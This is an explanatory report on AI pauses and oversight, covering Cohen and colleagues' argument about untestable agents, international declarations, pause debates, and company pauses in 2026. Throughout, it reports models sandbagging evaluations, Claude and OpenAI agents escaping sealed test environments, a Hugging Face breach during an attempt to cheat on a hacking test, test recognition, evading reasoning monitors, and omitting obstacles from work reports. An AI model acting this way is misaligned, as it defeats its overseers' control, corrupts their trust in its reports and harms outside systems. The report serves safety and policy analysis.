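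A model can also hide its abilities. Researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly on tests after working out that a high score would prevent their release. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that further training or better software tools can give a model new dangerous abilities after testing, and that researchers have got past a model's safety mechanisms by training it on a few examples, which could cost as little as $200. Testers can try such changes themselves, but they can't try everything that millions of users will. Testing before release also offers no protection if someone steals a dangerous model while the company is still testing it.

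Some tests themselves caused damage in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The test environments were supposed to be sealed off, but the models reached the open internet. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused external cyber tests and later resumed them with new controls. The Hugging Face breach also happened during an evaluation.

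Ordinary good security would prevent many such accidents. Testers can cut every connection to the outside world, check for gaps before they start, and watch the model throughout. But a completely sealed environment is less like the real world, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test.

### The argument against building agents that can't be tested

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024) that this conflict eventually becomes impossible to resolve. They focus on long-term planning agents, which are AI systems that choose plans based on how well they expect those plans to serve a goal over a long period.

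The argument is that such an agent has reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal, because almost any long-term plan works better if they can't. An agent that learned to pursue rewards has a more direct motive, because it could take control of whatever supplies the rewards and then stop anyone from interfering. Even an agent that hated no one would do this if it was good enough at planning to see the advantage and capable enough to act on it.

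Suppose a developer wants to test whether a very capable agent would escape human control if it could. If the test gives the agent a real opportunity to escape, the test is dangerous, because the agent may take it. If the opportunity is fake, the agent may notice and behave well until it gets a real one, so its good behaviour proves little. A test of a sufficiently capable agent is therefore likely to be either unsafe or uninformative. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow developers to build such agents. To enforce this, regulators would estimate the resources needed to build one, control those resources, and require developers to report on relevant systems.

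The conclusion applies only to "sufficiently capable" agents, and the paper did not claim that any existed in 2024. The 2026 incidents don't prove it, because agents that cheat on an evaluation are pursuing a short-term aim, and the people running the tests had left gaps in their security. But those incidents and Astra's ability to recognise tests show that both halves of the dilemma already occur in a mild form.

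Researchers who work on "AI control" have a partial answer. They try to make a system safe even if the model inside it has bad intentions. To test the safeguards, they tell the model to try as hard as it can to escape from a contained setting, and check whether the safeguards stop it. If they do, the model's intentions matter less. This works as long as the model can't fool the testers by holding back and the setting does contain it. The method is good for agents of limited ability, but it fails at the level of capability that worries Cohen and colleagues.

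A different answer is to rely less on behaviour. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will examine whether training gave a model any incentive to subvert its developers, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models. If researchers could read an agent's goals directly, they wouldn't need to test whether it tries to escape when given the chance. Nobody can yet do this reliably enough to depend on it, but the argument would be much weaker if researchers learned how.

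Developers could also test weaker agents, whose failures are survivable, and extrapolate to stronger ones, as engineers do with many dangerous machines. This is risky with AI agents because an agent too weak to escape has a reason to cooperate, and it loses that reason once it is strong enough to escape.

The practical objection is harder to answer. Regulators would have to say which systems count as long-term planning agents, and companies already train agents to carry out long tasks because customers want them. A broad definition would forbid many useful products, but developers could get around a narrow one by building the same thing from a chain of short-term steps. And if only some countries adopted the ban, developers in other countries might take the lead.

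The argument is most convincing as a rule that regulators shouldn't accept a clean test result as proof that a highly capable agent is safe, whoever ran the test. Whether this justifies a ban depends on how soon such agents could arrive and whether better evidence will be available by then. The Centre for Future Generations takes a similar view to Cohen and colleagues. It wants governments to define in advance which systems are too risky to develop, and to demand safety guarantees before development starts.

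### The September call and the Paris commitments

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a declaration that António Guterres welcomed at the UN. Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, with two from Finland. By the next day 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not.

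The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give qualified evaluators enough access, and they want governments to share reports of serious accidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification, and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). OpenAI had already called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.

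On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 politicians, company executives and researchers in Paris and online. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) has the fullest account of the promises. Developers promised to inform the public about known risks, let independent experts evaluate their systems, and set up ways to interrupt them. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Everyone will work towards a common evaluation framework that draws on the institutes' network, and results that aren't sensitive will go into a public repository.

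The two texts answer the report's five questions only in part:

| | September call | Paris commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What triggers action? | Capability thresholds, which it doesn't define | Serious incidents trigger alerts; no threshold for stopping |
| Who decides? | Possibly a new institution | Developers and governments, each in their own role |
| What stops? | Nothing automatically; states would meet | Developers must be able to interrupt their models |
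| Who checks? | Independent evaluators, and perhaps the institution | Independent evaluators, with some results made public |
| What ends it? | Not stated | Not stated |

The September call asks for "mandatory" tests, but it is not a binding agreement and creates no testing regime, as Hindustan Times (2026) points out. Each government would have to turn the demand into law. The call also asks for tests before release, but the accidents of 2026 happened during testing, before any release, so a rule that takes effect at release would not have prevented them.

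The Paris commitments go further on interruption and sharing warnings, and they include companies that build frontier models. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). A company could build an off switch and never use it, since the commitments don't specify what result or accident would require the company to use it. Somebody also has to decide which results are too sensitive to publish, and a company has an interest in defining "sensitive" broadly.

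The American Treasury secretary attended the Paris meeting and Britain's prime minister joined remotely, although neither government had signed the September call. China is not on the French list of participating governments, but Chinese experts have shown interest in international rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), which included contributors from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, proposes a framework centred on the UN. The report does not commit those companies or the Chinese government to letting foreign evaluators in.

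Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. That flexibility may be necessary for them to agree, but applying a shared threshold requires using the same test settings. If one institute allows an agent a single attempt and another allows ten, they could disagree about whether the same model has crossed the threshold.

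## The 2023 call for a six-month pause, and whether pausing lowers risk

If tests can't show that a powerful model is safe, developers could stop building stronger ones until they have better evidence. The best-known call for such a pause is an open letter from March 2023, the month OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

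### What the letter asked

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors. If the labs couldn't arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

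The proposed pause was narrower than its reputation, since companies could have continued to run and sell GPT-4 and to train weaker models. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret, so no other lab could be sure whether a planned model would exceed it. The letter named no inspector, and its "at least" six months was a minimum, not a condition for restarting. The Future of Life Institute cited human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research as precedents. Gain-of-function research is a weak precedent because the American pause on it had many gaps.

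Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the letter's launch, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Emad Mostaque, who then ran Stability AI. Yoshua Bengio signed too, and the total later passed 30,000. A few early names were false. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the letter leaked before its planned release and that pranksters added people who had not signed.

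No lab paused. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. If so, the pause would hardly have delayed the leading company, and its rivals could have used the six months to catch up with GPT-4. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI's social harms, objected that the letter promoted a science-fiction scenario at the expense of current problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought six months was too short and wanted an indefinite halt, because he feared that alignment might take decades. The letter probably helped put AI risk on governments' agendas, although the popularity of ChatGPT would have drawn their attention anyway.

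### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bengio and Wozniak signed again, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the businessman Richard Branson.

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What stops? | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
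| Who acts? | Labs, or governments if labs fail | Not stated |
| Who checks? | Not stated, though the pause must be verifiable | Not stated |
| What ends it? | No condition, but at least six months must pass | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |

The statement improves on the letter by saying what would end the restriction, but both conditions are vague. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count and how many can disagree before the consensus is no longer "broad". It's also unclear when the prohibition applies, since a lab that trains a slightly better programming model could be taking a step towards superintelligence or just improving a commercial product. Lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence in September 2026, and they will have to define in legal language when a ban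 begins to apply.

Polls suggest that many Americans like both ideas. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on AI research, and estimated that 51% of the public would support one and 25% would oppose it. The polling company YouGov found around 60% support with somewhat less neutral wording. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that policy at the time. Agreeing with a pollster also has no consequences for the respondent, so these polls are weak evidence of whether voters would accept slower growth or a Chinese lead.

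### What the time is for

The basic argument for a pause is that safety work takes time. In Carlsmith's harsh version, anyone who admits that humanity might survive only by slowing down, but refuses ever to slow down, is planning to die if that proves true. He wants society to have the option of restraint even if it never needs it.

Institutions also need time, and six months is very little for them. The government testing institutes took 20 months to get from their first joint exercise to their first best-practice guide.

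The claim that a pause gives society time to adapt is more doubtful. People could use a pause to adjust to existing AI, for example by retraining workers or fixing insecure software. But they also learn by living with each new generation of models, and a pause delays that experience. In *AI Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that policies to keep powerful AI out of circulation make the eventual shocks more sudden. He would rather make society more resilient, and he warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence concentrate corporate and government power.

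Safety researchers may also need frontier models, because they can't test a technique on a system that doesn't exist, and better models can help with the research. This is a weak objection to the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, since researchers would have spent those months working with GPT-4, which was brand new. It is a much stronger objection to a ten-year pause.

### Does unused computing power build up?

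A compute overhang could add more risk after a pause than the pause removed. Suppose the compute available for training doubles every six months, roughly its historical rate, even during a pause. A developer would have twice as much compute after a six-month pause and about 1,000 times as much after a five-year pause. If it used all of that compute at once, capabilities might jump, and safety researchers would have little time to study models of intermediate capability.

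In 2023, for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases in which steady growth paused for an outside reason and then a burst of progress returned it to the old trend. His answer to the title's question was no.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 when war diverted industry, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. Significant progress resumed only in 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds then rose very quickly for two years. They never quite reached the old trend, and another pause followed. American Prohibition might also have produced an overhang, since manufacturing improved while alcohol was illegal. But Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had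 suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger offers three explanations. Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave stricter rules behind, as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA did. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not come back. And if a banned technology accounts for much of the demand for its most important input, that input also improves more slowly. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones.

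A reader of AI Impacts replied that most technologies are held back by the difficulty of the research, while AI might be held back mainly by compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. That is a good objection, because although the historical search makes a large overhang less likely, none of its cases depended on one input as heavily as AI depends on chips. A ban that covered only training would also let companies keep buying chips to serve customers. Governments could limit chip production as well, but that would be a much broader intervention.

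### A model of early and late pauses

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan shows that a pause can raise or lower risk depending on when it starts. He models a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. In his example, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

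He divides the danger into two parts. State hazard comes from operating a model of a given capability, so it accumulates for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far capability rises, however long that takes. The hazard in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* is the speed at which capability rises, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the danger. The monthly hazards add up to a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

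Suppose the lab stops for 12 months and learns nothing. The pause only postpones its step hazard, because the lab still has the same progress to make afterwards. Its state hazard continues during the pause, so if compute doesn't grow, the pause adds 12 × *h* to the total without any benefit.

If compute does grow during the pause, the lab can make up some of the lost time. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so the lab restarts with four times as much. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the lab moves twice as fast at first and finishes the takeoff period only about five months late, having spent less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. A pause at the very start adds 0.028 to *H* while the lab waits with a relatively harmless model, but subtracts 0.201 later. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%.

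Pausing too late can raise the risk, because the lab then operates a dangerous model during the pause. A 12-month pause in which the lab learns nothing leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged if it begins 12.8 months into the takeoff period, and raises it if it begins any later.

Safety research during the pause can change the result. Ignoring the catch-up effect, an extra month is worthwhile if

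*m* × *A* > *w*

where *m* is the knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of standing still for a month. At the start, *m* × *A* is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and *w* is only 0.002. If the lab also moves its capability researchers' compute to safety work, a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

That figure mostly reflects an assumption. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan set *m* to match another AI Futures Project judgement, that strict safety regulation would reduce the risk to about 40%.

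Several other assumptions matter for the pause that teaches nothing:

- Compute keeps growing during the pause. If a ban discouraged chipmakers, as Heninger expects, there would be less overhang, but the early pause would also lose its advantage.
- State hazard rises steeply with capability. If it were the same for every model, even an early pause would raise the risk.
- Moving fast isn't dangerous in itself. If doubling the speed more than doubled the step hazard, the rush after a pause could wipe out the benefit.
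- The danger ends when the takeoff period does, and the lab obeys the rules.

The model assumes rapid catching up, which makes an early pause useful, but people who worry about overhang think rapid catching up makes a pause harmful. If they are right that safety checks fail when development speeds up, the five-point benefit could easily disappear.

The model limits delay but doesn't include an active rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped moving. Adding that year to the 18 months of full-speed development gives a limit of 30 months. Gan asks whether the lab can also keep the monthly hazard below about 5% throughout. Without safety knowledge, the final AI model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers must halve the danger nearly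 six times. At his assumed productivity, with all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no schedule can satisfy both limits. Governments don't know how productive the research will be, so a government that promises to stay both ahead and safe can't be sure it can do so.

### The people who die while waiting

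Delay also postpones whatever good superintelligence would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) for this reason favours haste in many cases. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering risky surgery. Refusing the operation isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect to live another 1,400. On those numbers, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

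Few people propose waiting forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Let *p* be the current risk of catastrophe at launch and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m₀* before a successful launch and *m₁* after it. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or zero if this is negative. With *m₀* at 1/40, *m₁* at 1/1,400 and a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives:

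| Fall in risk per year of safety work | Best delay | Risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Slow progress makes waiting pointless, and very fast progress soon makes it unnecessary. The long delays are in between.

These answers depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% annual chance of dying, while Carlsmith uses about 0.75%, the share of people who actually die each year. Using 0.75% lengthens the delay in the 10% row from 9.4 years to about 20. The best rate is probably somewhere in between, because people's risk of dying rises as they age during a two-decade wait.

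The larger dispute is about whose lives count. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. Carlsmith calls it a glaring moral omission to ignore future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1% a year. On that estimate, a year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count. He thinks that is quite easy to achieve for a few years, though maybe not for decades. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who signed the 2023 letter, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent (Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*). He is 58 and sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chances of reaching 65.

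Bostrom advises moving quickly towards a system with roughly human-level general ability, then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once such a system exists, because researchers can study it directly and use it as an assistant. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower but still rapid gains.

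This seems to conflict with Gan's warning about late pauses. Both can be right if the lab locks the system away while studying it, since Gan's state hazard comes from a model in operation. But researchers have to run a model to study it, and the Hugging Face breach happened during a test. A late pause is attractive only if containment works and the researchers learn quickly. Waiting can lower the risk even in Gan's own model. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff period and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9.2. The risk is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause at the start.

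### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm apart from delaying benefits. For example, a pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to stop when it matters. An ignored warning can also discredit the people who gave it if no disaster follows. The 2023 letter ran that risk, but it doesn't seem to have discredited the cause, since Anthropic's chief executive was arguing for slower development by 2026.

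A pause with incomplete coverage could also drive work abroad or into secret programmes. If it exempts national security, it could shift AI development from civilian labs to the military, with less public oversight. Closing these gaps requires stronger enforcement, and the necessary surveillance could push governments towards totalitarianism. A temporary ban might also become permanent by default.

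How serious these risks are depends on who pauses. A leading developer can pause by using up its own lead, which requires no new authority, and the pause ends naturally when a competitor catches up. Bostrom finds this option relatively attractive, but he thinks current leads amount to only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer but carries a greater risk of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international ban could cover military programmes that a national one might exempt, but it would be the hardest to end because development could not continue anywhere else.

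Carlsmith is more hopeful about cooperation. In his two-country example from the first section, each country has a good reason to hold back if it expects the other to do the same, because racing would make extinction much more likely. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did. The difference matters because assuming that China or America will cheat can help cause the cheating. However, a government that doesn't believe in the danger sees no reason to hold back.

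He also doubts that we should plan for a single pause. If researchers stop once, make some progress and then resume racing, they may face the same problem with the next generation of models. He would prefer a system that applies at every stage, with standards developers can realistically meet and permission to continue when they do. Demanding near-certainty or an overwhelming consensus could be a mistake, because other dangers accumulate during the wait. But he would build the means to slow or stop development now, before anyone knows how much slowing will be needed.

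## Company promises to stop, and the pauses of 2026

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, if a model reaches a set capability threshold. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and the developer can keep working in the meantime. Anthropic and OpenAI published the two best-known sets of these promises in 2023.

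### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels used to determine which laboratories may handle which germs. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. Under the policy, if Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would pause training until the safeguards were strong enough.

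Anthropic revised the details of this pledge well before dropping it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that the company had promised to define Level 4, including early-warning tests for it, before training a Level 3 model. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 protections because the model might help novices make biological weapons. By then the policy described the abilities that would call for Level 4 safeguards, but it no longer included the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. It's sensible to revise rules as evidence comes in, as the scientists at Asilomar planned to do, but a company about to reach a threshold has a strong interest in what the rule requires.

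Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic no longer has to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The company instead publishes Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its safety goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. Likewise, in Carlsmith's two-country example, a country that stops alone makes extinction more likely. However, Anthropic judges its own lead, and the new policy doesn't require a pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners and the old promise would have mattered most.

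### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set out its current levels. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing it.

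In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. 80,000 Hours sums this up as a rule that if someone else cuts corners, OpenAI might have to as well. That is a little harsh. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and make sure that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, although OpenAI decides whether it has met those conditions.

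Both companies' exceptions respond to the competitive pressure on a company that stops alone. 80,000 Hours argues that automated research will increase this pressure. For example, if AI made a rival's research three times as fast, the rival would make as much progress during a one-month pause as it makes in three months today. But AI companies still depend heavily on people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

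### The breach of Hugging Face

The UN panel's September brief concerned a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to an internal-only research model that was running with reduced safeguards.

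On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion, four days after Hugging Face had reported it publicly. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, and the company now accepts that it should have acted sooner on some early signals. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and returned to the user, but OpenAI describes a newer one that often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its restricted environment.

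The Preparedness Framework offered little protection here because its main requirement for High models takes effect at release, and OpenAI never meant to release this research model. The company had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so it did not monitor some runs in which models could use tools.

### OpenAI's pauses

After discovering the breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored restricted code execution, then decided separately when each kind of work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after the two weeks had ended. Sam Altman presented the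 pause as fulfilling a promise to intervene when capabilities outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

OpenAI imposed another restriction because of the framework itself. On 7 August it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. It paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports. The pause was precautionary, since OpenAI acted before it was sure Astra had crossed the threshold. On 28 August the company restarted its largest reinforcement learning run, which it had held back since the breach. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards good enough for release.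 OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

These restrictions hardly reduced the amount of training OpenAI did in the week after 7 August. In the training that OpenAI analysed, the allocation of graphics chips to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% that week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction still made sense if the danger was specific to Astra.

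OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included a test, based on the breach, that let models attack decoy targets instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In the British institute's simulated attack, described earlier, however, Astra went beyond its assigned targets much more often than an earlier OpenAI model. A company that relied only on its own test would have seen only the more reassuring result. But the tests measured different behaviour, and Astra can often tell when it is being tested, so neither result shows conclusively whether Astra is more likely than earlier models to go beyond its assigned task.

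The September pause was wider. On 20 September a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* notes that shortly before this, agents collecting data from US government websites had also gone beyond their tasks.

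OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, and announced it on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. To check its defences, the company had told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. Some succeeded and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and reported finding no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. These tests were useful, but they also show why Gan's model includes the danger of running a capable AI system during a pause.

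OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access. It has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under its new incident rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This trigger is much clearer than "unacceptable risk", and it applies during development.

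In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. OpenAI's own tests, discussed in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment measures. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The decline in honest reporting is awkward because communication with users was one of the reasons for the delay, though GPT-6.2 may still be better than the model OpenAI shelved.

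### Anthropic's pauses

After the accidents in its own evaluations, Anthropic halted external cyber tests in the summer. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, which it disclosed in a post on 31 August. A training environment is a set of tasks in which a model earns rewards for its results, so a badly designed one can teach the model to cheat. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that Anthropic temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

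Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The company had planned to start in November 2026, but on 30 November Dario Amodei announced that it would wait at least six weeks, until January 2027, and longer if he was still dissatisfied with its progress on safety.

Amodei said that no specific incident had caused the delay, according to Teknófilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* (2026). Anthropic wanted to make the model's behaviour more reliable and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. It is reviewing its training data and reward systems, and moving more than 100 additional employees to areas such as security and oversight. Smaller experiments continue. Amodei also promised that for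 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it to make future models more capable.

| Restriction and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Who decides on a restart | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's first pause, July–August | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; largest run held until 28 August | Smaller runs under new controls | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach |
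| OpenAI's limits on Astra, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber capability | Astra work below the new security standard | Compliant Astra work; training of other models | OpenAI, for each kind of work | Outsiders could test Astra, but not audit the limits |
| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September–1 October | A model reached the internet | Training and internal use of frontier models | Public use of released models; break-out tests | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had reviewed its systems, but not verified its fixes |
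| GPT-6.1 Astra, late September | Poor respect for limits and communication with users | Release | Work on GPT-6.2 | OpenAI, which released GPT-6.2 instead | None announced for the decision |
| Anthropic's summer pause, disclosed 31 August | Accidents during evaluations | External cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Lower-risk training | Anthropic | None announced for the pause |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 to at least January 2027 | Concern about security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller experiments and product releases | Anthropic | None announced for the dates |

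Only the August limits on Astra followed from a published capability threshold. Accidents prompted three of the other restrictions, and managers' judgement led to the remaining two. The companies wanted stronger security or better evidence of alignment before restarting, but they didn't publish a specific test result that would end a restriction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage of development. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This is better than leaving these decisions to whoever runs the training, but everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its parent foundation.

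### Are the companies making real sacrifices?

There is good evidence that companies give something up to do safety work. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors. It also moved staff to security work and delayed its largest training run by weeks. Amodei, quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. For example, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Even a six-week delay can matter in a close race, since it would halve a three-month lead if it carried through to the finished model.

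OpenAI also voluntarily disclosed that other models took up most of the computing power Astra lost, and that agents escaped during its security tests. Both facts weaken its case, and a company interested only in publicity would probably have left them out.

The blog Tech Trenches argues against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see when pretraining really begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing commercial products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The delay affects a future model, so it costs the company no sales this quarter.

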